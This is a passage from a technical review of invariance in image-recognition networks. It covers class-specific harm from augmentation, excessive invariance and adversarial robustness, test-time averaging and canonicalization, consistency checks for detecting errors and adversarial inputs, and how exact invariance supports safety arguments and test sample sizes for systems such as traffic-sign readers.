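| Mild (at least 60% of the photograph) | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| Strong (at least 8%) | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Strong, but none for the harmed classes | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Strong, but milder for classes that attract errors | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

The first two rows also show how an average hides the harm. Strong cropping lowers the scores of the 50 classes by 5.2 points, but they are only 5% of all classes, so the average falls by only about 0.3. The other classes gain 2.5 points, which raises the average by 2.4. A safety assessor who sees only the average would approve the change, even if safety depended on one of the 50 classes.

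Part of the measured harm comes from the test labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many show several objects or fit two classes equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test, counting every plausible label as correct. The drop in accuracy for the 50 classes shrank from about 5 points to about 1, and no class lost more than 11 points. The strongest cropping now gave the highest accuracy for "barn spider", the best-known example of harm.

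Some harm remained. Of the confusions examined in the most affected classes, 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and another 10% were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

*A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) reports larger differences on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Accuracy on "coat" began to fall from 86% when cropping removed 10% of the width and height, and was close to zero when it removed 43%. Accuracy on "sandal" was still rising at 10% and peaked at 99.4% when cropping removed 36%. Lost label information may not explain the whole drop, because the enlarged crops also make garments look bigger in training than in the test. A Swin transformer was more robust or behaved differently.

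Balestriero and colleagues also found class-level harm with weight decay, a general penalty on large weights that contains no knowledge about images. With 99% confidence, weight decay failed to raise accuracy for 15.3% of the classes in ResNet-50. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the question to methods that blend two training pictures. Any method that limits effective capacity may harm some classes more than others, so class-by-class results are worth checking even when the invariance is true.

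### Robustness bought with blindness

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a model fail. In the familiar kind, a tiny change alters the model's answer but not the correct label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, contrast these with invariance-based examples, in which the change alters the correct label but not the model's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) reports, across several tasks and types of architecture, that deep networks ignore a wide range of changes that matter to the task.

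Making a model less sensitive to small perturbations need not fix its weak response to changes that matter. Suppose a linear model maps the input (x₁, x₂) to the features (x₁, 0.01x₂). The features never change by more than the input does, but they barely respond to x₂. Halving the first feature reduces the model's sensitivity to small perturbations, but its response to x₂ stays just as weak.

The usual defence against small adversarial perturbations that change a network's answer is to train the network to keep its answer for every picture within some pixel distance of a training picture. This can make excessive invariance worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that pixel distance is only a crude measure of visual similarity, so a network that becomes too robust in this sense becomes insensitive to changes in what the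 picture means.

For example, take a grey picture of a "30" speed limit sign with 32×32 pixels and brightness values from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of √(1,024 × 0.1²) = 3.2, and the sign still means 30. Closing the open side of the 3, so that the sign reads 80, might take a change of 0.8 in 10 pixels, which is a distance of √(10 × 0.8²), or about 2.5. A network that gives the same answer for every picture within 3.2 of the original will therefore read the altered sign as 30.

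A proof of robustness doesn't help here, because it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even though the correct answer has changed. The same paper describes attacks of this kind on networks with certified robustness. The changes were small enough for the certificate to cover, but people assigned the altered pictures to another class.

A stated invariance to brightness avoids this problem because it requires equal answers only across changes in brightness, which do not turn a 30 into an 80. Robustness within a pixel distance requires equal answers for every change within that distance, including changes that alter the picture's meaning.

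### Rotations and pixel changes together

A designer may want a network to withstand both rotations and small pixel changes. The two goals conflict if rotation brings the classes closer together. Suppose one class is a point at 0° on a circle of radius 1, and another is a point at 90°. They are 1.41 apart, so a classifier can tolerate any change of up to half that distance, 0.71, to either point.

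Now suppose the classifier must also tolerate rotations of up to 30° and be equally robust around the rotated points. The nearest rotated copies lie at 30° and 60° and are 0.52 apart, so the limit drops to 0.26. If the classes instead lie at the same angle but at distances 1 and 2 from the centre, rotation never brings them closer together, and the limit stays at 0.5.

In the experiments of Moskalev and colleagues, penalizing violations of rotation invariance lowered both accuracy and sensitivity to small changes. That looks more like excessive invariance than a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. Their networks were small, so the designer of a large recognizer would need to measure accuracy and both kinds of robustness on the same network.

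### Limiting the invariance

If an invariance is only partly true, a model cannot be made exactly invariant to small tilts alone, such as those of up to 15 degrees, because tilts add up. If a 15-degree tilt never changes a network's output, then six in a row, which make a quarter turn, cannot change it either. In Petrache and Trivedi's terms, the transformations to which a model is exactly invariant always form a group, while those to which it is invariant up to some error ε need not.

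A restricted invariance therefore has to be approximate or apply only to upright originals. One approximate method averages a model's output over all tilts between −15 and 15 degrees. Tilting the picture by 10 degrees replaces a third of the angles in this window, so the average changes by at most a third of the output's range. A window of ±45 degrees would lower this limit to a ninth, but it would include tilts at which arrows start to become ambiguous.

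Another option is to keep the symmetry only in the early layers. The hybrid octic networks of Nordström and colleagues do this, and they were usually more accurate than the fully invariant ones but did not guarantee invariance. Other methods adjust the augmentation to the content. *IPF-RDA* (2025) leaves the points that matter most for the class unchanged. *Class-specific Data Augmentation for Plant Stress Classification* (2024) chooses augmentations for each class with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and selects the best, and reports a rise in mean accuracy per class from 95.09% to 97.61%. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes, and reports that its training method reduces this effect.

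Checking an invariance takes less work before imposing it than afterwards. The designer can transform a random sample of pictures and ask people to label the results without seeing the originals. If none of 300 transformed pictures changes its label, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of changes is below 1%. Each class needs its own sample of 300, because a pooled sample would contain few "keep left" signs. For the 43 classes of the German benchmark, that means about 12,900 labels.

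The test that Hölzl and colleagues used to detect a natural upright can't replace this check, because it measures whether all orientations are equally common, not whether a rotation changes the label.

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend comparing the trained network with a second one trained on milder augmentation. For each class, the designer counts the pictures of that class that the network missed and the pictures from other classes that it wrongly assigned to that class. Angelakis and Rass vary the augmentation strength in coarse steps, with a few training runs at each step, which reduced the number of networks they had to train from 1,860 to 112. Even 112 training runs may be too many for a large network, and comparing only two strengths can miss a class whose accuracy peaks between them.

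## How can an invariance be used after training?

Designers who cannot redesign or retrain a network can still use a known invariance by changing how they run the network. Orbit averaging and canonicalization make the answers agree across transformed copies of an input. A consistency check doesn't change the network's output, but flags inputs whose transformed copies produce different answers.

### Averaging over the orbit

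Orbit averaging makes any trained network exactly invariant to a finite group of transformations by averaging its class probabilities over every transformed copy of a photograph. For segmentation, the program undoes the transformation on each output mask before averaging, which makes the result equivariant. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, point out that averaging also preserves continuity, so if the network's output changes gradually with the input, the average does too.

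Averaging a model's outputs over all transformed copies of an input takes |G| forward passes, where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. That is 4 passes for quarter turns, 8 for the octic group, 50,176 for all wrap-around shifts of a 224×224 photograph, and 200,704 for those shifts combined with quarter turns. Averaging over a random sample of the copies takes fewer passes, but the result is only approximately invariant.

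Averaging also depends on how well the network classifies the rotated copies. Suppose a network gives an upright stop sign a probability of 0.90 for "stop" and 0.05 for "no entry". On the three rotated copies, it gives "stop" 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, and "no entry" 0.60, 0.50 and 0.65. The averages are 0.40 for "stop" and 0.45 for "no entry", so the averaged network is wrong in all four orientations. The original network was right on the upright sign, which is the only orientation a car's camera normally records. Test-time averaging closed the gap to the invariant model in Adly's experiment, but the network being averaged had trained on all the rotated copies.

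### Turning the input to a standard pose

Canonicalization needs only one run of the network, after the program chooses a pose. For the 2×2 picture with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, the program could turn the picture until its brightest pixel is at the top left. All four rotations of the picture then become the same picture, with 4 and 3 above 2 and 1, so the network must give them the same answer.

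A program can estimate the pose directly, for example with a small equivariant network whose output turns with the picture. It can also search for the pose, using a method that Kaba and colleagues proposed in 2022. The designer chooses a function E, called the energy, which assigns a number to every picture. The program then applies the transformation that makes this number smallest:

h(x) = the t in G that minimizes E(t(x))

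Neither E nor the network has to be invariant. Rotating the input leaves the set of candidate pictures unchanged, so the search ends at the same picture, as long as only one candidate has the lowest energy.

When two pixels are almost equally bright, a small change in one can change how the rule turns the picture. For example, a picture with 4 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 3.99 in the bottom row stays as it is, because its brightest pixel is already at the top left. If the last pixel brightens from 3.99 to 4.01, the rule turns the picture upside down, and the network receives 4.01 and 1 above 2 and 4. A change of 0.02 in one pixel has changed the top-right pixel from 2 to 1.

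No rule can avoid such jumps. Suppose a picture changes gradually into its own upside-down copy, and at every stage a half turn would change how it looks. The rule must produce the same standard picture at the start and at the end, so it must choose different rotations there. It has only four rotations to choose from, so its choice must switch abruptly somewhere along the way, and the picture that enters the network jumps at that point.

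Dym and colleagues prove similar results for point clouds, which are lists of points in space, such as the positions of the atoms in a molecule. Every rule for rotating clouds of two or more points in the plane into a standard orientation has a jump somewhere, as does every rule for putting such points in a standard order. For example, one rule rotates the cloud about the origin until its first point lies directly to the right of the origin. Suppose the second point is at (1, 0). If the first point is at (0.01, 0), the cloud doesn't move. If the first point is at (−0.01, 0), the rule rotates the cloud by 180 degrees and the second point lands at (−1, 0). Sorting a list of single numbers is continuous, however, and so is shifting a cloud until its first point lies at the origin.

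A jump in the pose does no harm if the network gives nearly the same answer in both poses, but a designer can't assume this for a network that needs canonicalization. Dym and colleagues instead average the network's outputs over a few poses, with weights that change gradually, so that a pose's weight falls to zero before the program drops it. To make a network invariant to the order of ten distinct points in three dimensions, this method needs at most 27 orderings instead of all 3,628,800.

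### Pretrained models as judges of the pose

A standard pose makes the answers agree, but the network may never have trained on pictures in that pose. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, therefore search for the most typical version of a picture, on the assumption that networks work best on typical pictures. Their method, FoCal, takes its energy from two large pretrained models:

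- CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text. The energy is low when the picture matches one class name much better than it matches the average class name.
- Stable Diffusion generates pictures by removing noise. The program adds noise to the picture and measures how badly the model predicts it. The error tends to be smaller for typical pictures.

FoCal tries all eight rotations. For colour shifts or camera positions, it uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the energies found so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. This usually takes 50 to 100 candidates, and FoCal has to create and score each one, so it is much slower than a single run of the network.

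FoCal needs no training, yet it matched or beat PRLC, a canonicalizer trained for a particular data set, in every rotation test from the PRLC paper. On ImageNet, which PRLC had not been trained on, FoCal was up to 11 points better. It also raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average for pictures with shifted colours and by 4.1 points for changed contrast, although methods trained specifically for colour correction did better.

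Ordinary augmentation can work as well as FoCal for plain rotations. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, a small network reached 72.0% accuracy with augmentation, 72.1% with FoCal and 73.2% with both. A designer who can retrain the network can therefore get nearly the same result without FoCal's extra running time.

The largest gains came from changes of viewpoint. A generative model built a three-dimensional object from one picture, the program rendered it from many directions, and FoCal picked a view. Accuracy on the worst viewpoints rose from 12% to 62%. On frames from real videos, it rose by 43.8 points when the classifier had first given the correct label a probability below 0.3, and by 26.8 points when that probability was below 0.5. The test included these frames because the classifier had done badly on them, so almost any other view might have helped. The gains don't show how FoCal would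 affect pictures that the classifier already handles well.

The invariance is only approximate for changes of viewpoint. The generative model must generate surfaces that the photograph doesn't show, so the answer could be wrong if it depends on them. The designer still has to choose the transformations, because a search over all rotations would make arrows pointing in different directions look the same.

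Rahman and colleagues found that canonicalization can lower accuracy on photographs. In their tests with resized objects, a small trained network chose among 64 ways of undoing the resizing. For four pretrained networks, ImageNet accuracy was 1.3 to 4.3 points lower than with augmentation, because the correction distorted the picture. Correcting the networks' internal features instead raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points, but that method adds parts to each network and fine-tunes it, so it can't be used on a network that has to stay unchanged.

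### Rejecting an image when the answers disagree

A consistency check runs the network on an input and on a transformed copy, and rejects the input if the outputs differ too much. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, observed that a network's output tends to be more stable when its answer is correct. They trained a small second network to predict errors from the outputs on several copies. A year later, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, reduced the idea to a single threshold:

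1. The program runs the network on the image and obtains a probability p_c for each class c.
2. It runs the network on a transformed copy, such as the mirror image, and obtains the probabilities q_c.
3. It calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_c ln(p_c/q_c), which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal.
4. It rejects the image if the divergence exceeds a threshold τ. The designer sets τ so that the check rejects only a small share of correct answers, for example 1%.

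Suppose a network gives a speed-limit sign a probability of 0.9 for "30" and 0.1 for "80". If a slightly shifted copy gets 0.8 and 0.2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions is 0.04. If the copy instead gets 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.79. For road signs, this check should use a shift or a change in brightness. A mirror flip would raise false alarms because it changes "turn left" into "turn right".

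The check still works if the network was trained on data augmented with the same transformation, because augmentation doesn't force the outputs for an input and its transformed copy to be equal. Bahat and colleagues compared networks trained with and without mirrored copies of CIFAR-10 images and found no meaningful difference in how well the check detected errors.

Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The simplest alternative is to reject answers whose highest class probability is low, which takes only one run of the network. These are the results for ordinary mistakes:

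| Data set | Highest class probability | Divergence | Trained detector on several copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

The divergence adds very little to the network's own confidence score for detecting ordinary mistakes. It did worse than the confidence score on versions of the STL-10 and CIFAR-100 networks that had received extra training against adversarial examples. The trained detector is better on all three data sets, but it needs labelled examples of mistakes and six runs of the network per image.

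The check worked much better against adversarial examples. When attackers wanted any wrong answer, the check with mirror flips scored 0.94 and 0.98 on two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.97 on ImageNet. When attackers wanted a particular wrong answer on ImageNet, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 98% of the altered images. These attackers did not know about the check.

### How much does rejection lower the error rate?

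Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images, and the check flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct answers:

| | Images | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 9,500 | 475 | 9,025 |
| Total | 10,000 | 875 | 9,125 |

The error rate among accepted images is 100/9,125, or 1.1%, down from 5%. More than half of the 875 flagged images are false alarms, but the system still has to handle all of them another way, for example by waiting for the next camera frame or handing over to the driver.

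These invented rates are optimistic for ordinary mistakes. If the detector's outputs for wrong and correct answers follow two bell curves of equal width, Bahat and colleagues' ImageNet score of 0.852 corresponds to catching about 43% of errors at 5% false alarms. About 283 errors would then remain among 9,308 accepted images, an error rate of 3.0%. To catch 80% of errors at 5% false alarms, the detector would need a score of about 0.96.

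Alarms also become less informative as the network improves. If it misclassified only 50 of the 10,000 images, a check with the original rates would flag 40 errors and about 498 correct answers, so only 7% of the alarms would point to real errors.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network can also fail because an input is unlike anything in its training data. As noted earlier, learned invariance weakens on such inputs, and *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) uses violations of a learned invariance or equivariance to detect them. It sets the detection threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that controls the rate of false alarms.

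The designer sets aside k familiar examples that the network did not train on. The program applies several random transformations to each and adds up the resulting violations to get a score. It scores each new input in the same way and calculates:

P = (number of set-aside examples with at least this score + 1) / (k + 1)

The method flags the input if P is below a chosen limit ε. With 999 examples and ε = 0.05, it flags an input when at most 48 of them have a score at least as high. If the input comes from the same distribution as the examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the probability of a false alarm is at most ε. This holds for any network and any way of scoring the violations. The probability is an average over possible sets of examples, so the false-alarm rate for one particular set can be somewhat higher than ε.

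The bound covers only false alarms, and the detection rate depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training data. Kaur and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, using five transformations per picture and a threshold that accepted 90% of familiar pictures. The method flagged 94% of pictures of house numbers but only 49% of pictures from CIFAR-100, which resemble those in CIFAR-10. A threshold on a classifier's highest probability flagged 56% of the house numbers and 51% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. With 20 transformations per picture, the method flagged 97% and 51%, respectively.

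These results came from a separate network that predicts which transformation the program has applied. Its prediction should change with the transformation, so the score measures a violation of equivariance. On sound recordings, Kaur and colleagues tested the more direct method of comparing a classifier's outputs on an input and its transformed copies. With 20 transformations, the method scored only 0.60 on average at telling familiar from unfamiliar recordings, where guessing gives 0.5. A designer who wants to check an existing classifier should therefore not expect the image results to carry over.

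FoCal can also check an input's pose. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues compared an image's energy with those of copies rotated 90 degrees in each direction. They used the difference to distinguish upright images from others with 95% accuracy. A system could use this comparison to start the full search only when an image seems rotated, or to warn that the camera has tilted.

### Testing without labels before release

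Metamorphic testing applies the same comparison before release. It comes from software engineering, where testers often don't know a program's correct output, so they specify how the output should change when the input changes. They call this a metamorphic relation. An invariance is one such relation. Another is the rule that an object detector's bounding box should move ten pixels when the photograph does.

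DeepTest, which Tian, Pei and colleagues published in 2018, applied this method to self-driving cars. It altered driving scenes with transformations such as blur, rain and changes in brightness, then checked whether a network's steering angle stayed nearly the same. This check did not require knowing the correct steering angle for each altered scene.

The method needs no labels because, if the transformation preserves the label, different answers for an original and its copy can't both be right. If the answers differ for a share d of the pairs, the average error rate over originals and copies is at least d/2. A test drive could supply many thousands of such pairs. If the assumed invariance is false, as mirror invariance is for "keep left" signs, a correct network would appear faulty.

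This lower bound can be far below the true error rate. In Shifman and Weiss' measurements, a random one-pixel shift changed 2.4% of DINOv2's labels. A tester with no labelled photographs could conclude from this that the average error rate is at least 1.2%. The actual error rate on the unshifted photographs was 15.9%. Most of the network's mistakes stay the same after the shift, so metamorphic testing can reveal faults but can't replace a labelled test set.

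In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019), Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues applied the method to a running system. They trained a classifier on 15 categories, such as submarines and container ships, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Their detector rotates an image in half-degree steps and records how much the probability of the original answer changes. For one attacked image, a half-degree rotation lowered the probability of "submarine" from about 73% to 13%.

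The detector compares these changes with a cut-off based on their mean and standard deviation for clean images. Its accuracy rose as it combined more angles, up to 60, and Mekala and colleagues report up to 96.85% on new images. They tested one simple attack, in which the attacker knew the classifier but did not try to fool the detector.

### Attackers who know about the check

An informed attacker looks for a change that produces the wrong answer on both the image and its transformed copy. Bahat and colleagues simulated this by adding an "attack detected" class to the network and using a standard attack to reach a chosen wrong class while avoiding the new one. They set the threshold at 1% false alarms and used 250 ImageNet images:

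| Transformation in the check | Attacks that passed, ordinary check | Attacks that passed, sharpened check |
|---|---|---|
| Slight zoom | 97% | 55% |
| Mirror flip | 100% | 53% |
| Half-pixel shift | 93% | 84% |

The sharpened check divides the network's raw scores by a number between 0.12 and 0.16 before converting them to probabilities, so that the divergence depends mainly on the few most likely classes. It also forced the attacker to change the images more. With mirror flips, the average distortion was ten times that of an attack that ignored the check, and Bahat and colleagues describe it as easily visible. This visibility protects a system only if a person looks at the images, which doesn't happen when a car reads signs by itself.

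Using more transformations helps detect attacks that don't adapt to the detector. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, tested a range of transformations against three standard attacks and found that no single one detected them all reliably. They trained a neural network to combine the scores from nine transformations and report that it did much better than any one alone. But an attacker who knows about a trained detector can try to fool that network too. Bahat and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner in which detectors of this kind were the easiest to defeat, so they kept their own check simple.

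### Why a built-in invariance disables its own check

A network that is exactly invariant to a transformation gives the same output for an image and its transformed copy, whether the answer is right or wrong. The divergence between them is always zero, so the check accepts every image. In Shifman and Weiss' comparison, AFC, the network that is exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts, misclassified about a quarter of the photographs, and a check that uses wrap-around shifts would flag none of these errors.

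Partial invariance weakens the check by degrees. When a one-pixel shift changes a share d of the labels, comparing the labels can't flag more than that share of the photographs. The largest possible share of errors that it can catch is therefore d divided by the error rate. Shifman and Weiss' figures for random shifts that bring in new pixels at the border give these limits:

| Network | Error rate | Labels changed | Most errors the check could flag |
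|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 24% |
| OpenCLIP | 30.7% | 5.6% | 18% |
| DINOv2 | 15.9% | 2.4% | 15% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 16.5% | 2.1% | 13% |
| AFC | 25.1% | 0.9% | 4% |

Comparing probabilities can flag more errors than comparing labels, because the probabilities may shift while the label stays the same. Comparing probabilities doesn't help when the invariance is exact.

Condurache proposes using known invariances both in the design and in a check during operation. The same invariance can't serve both purposes, so a designer has to divide them. For example, a recognizer could have shift invariance built into its layers and use small changes in brightness for the check. If a network is exactly invariant, every image should pass a check for the built-in invariance, so that check can't detect a doubtful image, though it can still detect a programming or hardware fault.

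Orbit averaging partly avoids the conflict. The averaged output is invariant, so comparing it across copies reveals nothing, but the separate outputs that go into the average can still disagree. In the stop-sign example, the average favours "no entry" by 0.45 to 0.40, while the upright picture alone gives "stop" a probability of 0.90. A system could use the average as its answer and the spread of the separate outputs as its alarm, without running the network again. A network with the invariance built into its layers has no separate outputs to compare.

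## What can an invariance add to a safety argument?

A safety argument starts with a claim about a system and a stated use, for example that a car reads speed-limit signs reliably enough on German roads in daylight. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Schwalbe (2023), in slides from the automotive supplier Continental, lists the parts of the argument as the main claim, its sub-claims, the strategy that connects them, and the evidence. The reasoning can be deterministic, as in a proof that covers every case; probabilistic, as in a test that puts an upper bound on an error rate; or qualitative, as when engineers explain why a review would catch a certain mistake.

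In this field, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers risk from malfunctions, such as a broken camera or a programming fault. A second road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers risk from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, and from misuse the manufacturer could have foreseen. A network that misreads a sign because the picture moved by one pixel has not malfunctioned, so its mistake belongs mainly under ISO 21448.

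When a conventional program fails, engineers can usually trace the failure to a line of code or a missing requirement and then show that they have removed the cause. A trained network has millions of weights, and engineers can't read from any single one what a stop sign looks like. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a gap between established safety principles and machine-learning research, which tries to lower generalization error, adapt models to new conditions and detect unusual inputs. Condurache argues that generalization can connect the two fields.

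### Condurache's argument

Condurache gave *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* as a keynote lecture at the International Conference on Intelligent Computer Communication and Processing in October 2021, according to the University of Lübeck's *Publications*. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments. It begins with nine safety concerns from earlier work, groups them by cause, and links eight of them to factors in the generalization bounds:

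| Cause | Concern | What goes wrong | Factor in the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from correlations | Incomprehensible behaviour | Nobody can explain a decision by its causes | none |
| Poor development environment | Quality of labels | Labels are wrong or incomplete | training error |
| | Separation of training and test data | Test examples depend on training examples | independence of the examples |
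| Bad data | Inappropriate sample | The sample does not cover the task | size and suitability of the sample |
| | Distribution shift | Conditions change during the system's lifetime | suitability of the sample |
| | Missing long tail | The sample lacks very rare events | size and suitability of the sample |
| Poor design | Brittleness | An irrelevant change in the input leads to a wrong answer | complexity of the hypothesis space, suitability of the sample |
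| | Unreliable confidence | The network is confident when it is wrong | complexity of the hypothesis space, suitability of the sample |
| | Wrong metrics | Training optimizes the wrong quantity | complexity of the hypothesis space, training error |

Condurache says designers can do little about incomprehensible behaviour. The other eight concerns all lead to poor estimates of generalization, so he concludes that, at least for them, safety means performance. He regards a good development environment as a matter of ordinary engineering skill, which leaves design and data as the main topics of a safety argument.

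For design, he recommends using prior knowledge, with invariance as the main example, to control effective capacity and to check answers in operation. He finds this attractive for safety because prior knowledge also introduces "a certain amount of causality".

He ranks data above design because even the best design can generalize badly if the data are unsuitable. His table supports this ranking, since the suitability of the sample affects five concerns and the complexity of the hypothesis space affects only three.

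For tasks as varied as driving, he proposes continuous sampling. A fleet of cars gathers data and sends back selected examples. The developers label and check them, divide them into training and test sets, train and verify a new version, and install it in the fleet. The most useful examples are those the current version handles badly. A car can find some of them by comparing its planned reaction with the human driver's, or by comparing what it perceives with a detailed map. Simulation can supply extremely rare cases. The cycle ends when the system performs so well in use that it needs no further development.

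### From average error to safety

A generalization bound limits the average error on data from one distribution. Suppose a recognizer misreads 0.1% of all signs, and 2% of all signs are stop signs. If all the mistakes fell on stop signs, it would misread 5% of them. The average also counts reading "80" as "70" and reading "30" as "80" as equal errors. O'Brien (2022), in a dissertation at Johns Hopkins University, criticizes machine-learning metrics for measuring the average probability of success without separating harmful failures from harmless ones.

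Developers can reduce this problem by bounding the rate of each dangerous mistake separately and working out how often it would lead to a hazard. Suppose a car passes 20 speed-limit signs an hour and reads 0.1% of them as a higher limit, which is one mistake every 50 hours. If a comparison with a map catches 90% of these mistakes, one gets through every 500 hours. The safety target would apply to this last figure, together with how severe the consequences are and whether the driver can still react. An invariance can lower the misreading rate, but developers can't use it to determine how severe a mistake is or how often the map is wrong.

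The bound also assumes that operating conditions stay the same. According to O'Brien, neural networks often perform worse when conditions change, and earlier methods of training them for new conditions do not predict how well they will perform there.

Exact invariance can help a safety argument when conditions change in the way the invariance covers. If a camera mount slips and every sign appears ten pixels lower, a network with exact shift invariance keeps the same error rate, even if its training data contain no pictures from a slipped camera, provided that the signs stay clear of the border. Shift invariance doesn't help with fog, a dirty lens or a new sign design.

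Continuous sampling addresses these other changes, but it doesn't guarantee steady improvement. *On Safety in Machine Learning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, presents simple learning problems in which more data can worsen performance at any sample size. As a partial remedy, the thesis offers a procedure that adopts a new model only if that model performs significantly better on validation data. It also finds that a strictly tighter generalization bound does not imply better performance, so a designer can't justify an invariance merely by showing that it tightens a bound.

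Dietterich (2025) agrees with Condurache that data is important and recommends deliberately collecting examples to cover all scenarios. But he also states that no single validation method is enough to ensure safety, and that "design is never finished". On that view, developers should keep watching for anomalies and near misses even after performance appears good enough to end Condurache's cycle.

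### How much causality does an invariance bring in?

A known invariance contains some causal knowledge. "Moving the photograph doesn't change the type of sign" describes what would happen if somebody moved it, whereas a correlation only describes which things tend to occur together. After an accident, investigators can use this knowledge to narrow down the reason for the network's mistake. If the network is exactly shift invariant, it would have given the same wrong answer for every other position of the sign, so they can rule out position, though they still have to find the actual reason.

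An invariance may explain little about how a network classifies images, as the example of cows and camels from Sagel and colleagues shows. Shifting a picture moves the animal and the background together, so a network with perfect shift invariance can still rely on the background and call a cow on a beach a camel. The designer has supplied correct causal knowledge about position, but the network has still learned a misleading correlation between the animal and its background.

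Condurache links three concerns to the complexity of the hypothesis space, and an invariance helps most clearly with brittleness, where an irrelevant change to the input leads to a wrong answer. He attributes brittleness to a hypothesis space of unsuitable complexity, which is less likely to capture which inputs are similar and which are different. Exact invariance to a stated change gives a more direct argument, because that change cannot alter the answer for any input, and the argument doesn't depend on an estimate of capacity.

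The benefit for the other two concerns is less certain. An exactly invariant network is equally confident in its answer across an orbit, so if it is confidently wrong about one picture, it is confidently wrong about all the shifted copies. Invariance also cannot correct a training objective that treats all mistakes as equally serious.

If a model is exactly invariant to a transformation, it gives the same answer for the original and transformed inputs even when that answer is wrong, so comparing the two can't reveal the error. In a safety argument, the invariance therefore can't count both as a property of the design and as a way to detect wrong answers.

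### What exact invariance adds to testing

Developers can put an upper bound on the error rate of a finished network without knowing its capacity, by applying the first step of the PAC proof to that network alone. They test it on 3,000 independent images that played no part in its development. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the probability of no mistakes would be just under 5%. So if the network makes no mistakes, they can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%.

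The size of the hypothesis space doesn't appear in this calculation, so the result means the same for a network with a thousand weights as for one with a billion. Lower effective capacity may make training more likely to produce a network that passes the test, but it doesn't add to the 95% confidence that the test provides.

Capacity matters again, though much less, if the developers use the same images to choose among several networks. Suppose they have ten finished versions and want the guarantee to hold for whichever one makes no mistakes. The hypothesis space in the PAC bound then consists of these ten networks, and the test needs (ln 10 + ln 20)/0.001, or about 5,300, images. The developers must finish all ten before they look at any test results.

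A network with a true error rate of 0.05% satisfies the claim, but it has only a 22% chance of making no mistakes on 3,000 images. If the developers decide in advance to allow one mistake, they need about 4,740 images. To support an error rate below one in a million, they would need about 3 million images without a mistake. The German traffic-sign benchmark has about 12,600 test pictures, an average of about 290 per class. Even if these were all independent, a perfect score on 290 pictures would only support an error rate below about 1% for that class.

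Now suppose that a laboratory wants to make the 0.1% claim separately for microscope slides in each of four orientations. It needs 3,000 images for each orientation, or 12,000 in total. With a network that is exactly invariant to quarter turns, 3,000 images are enough, because a correct answer in one orientation is then a correct answer in all four. This saving depends on three conditions:

- The network's invariance is exact. A high average consistency score is not enough.
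- The correct label is also the same in all four orientations.
- The images differ only in orientation. If the microscope's lighting is uneven, the bright area stays in place when a technician turns the slide, so the new picture is not an exact rotated copy of the old one.

If the last two conditions hold, the laboratory doesn't need new photographs to test an ordinary network either. It can rotate the first 3,000 on a computer and run the network on all the copies. Exact invariance then saves computation, but no photographs or labels:

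| | Ordinary network | Exactly invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new ones for each orientation | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Photographs, rotated by computer | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Runs of the network, four orientations | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Runs of the network, all wrap-around shifts of a 224×224 picture | about 150 million | 3,000 |

The saving is small for four orientations but large for 50,176 shifts. An ordinary network that is correct on every upright image could still fail on some of the rotated copies, whereas an exactly invariant network that is correct on every upright image would also be correct on all the copies.

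A proof of invariance based on the architecture also remains valid after retraining, because it holds for all values of the weights. This is useful in Condurache's cycle, where the fleet regularly receives new versions. If the network only learned the invariance through data augmentation, the developers would have to measure it again for each version. In either case, they must still test each version's accuracy.

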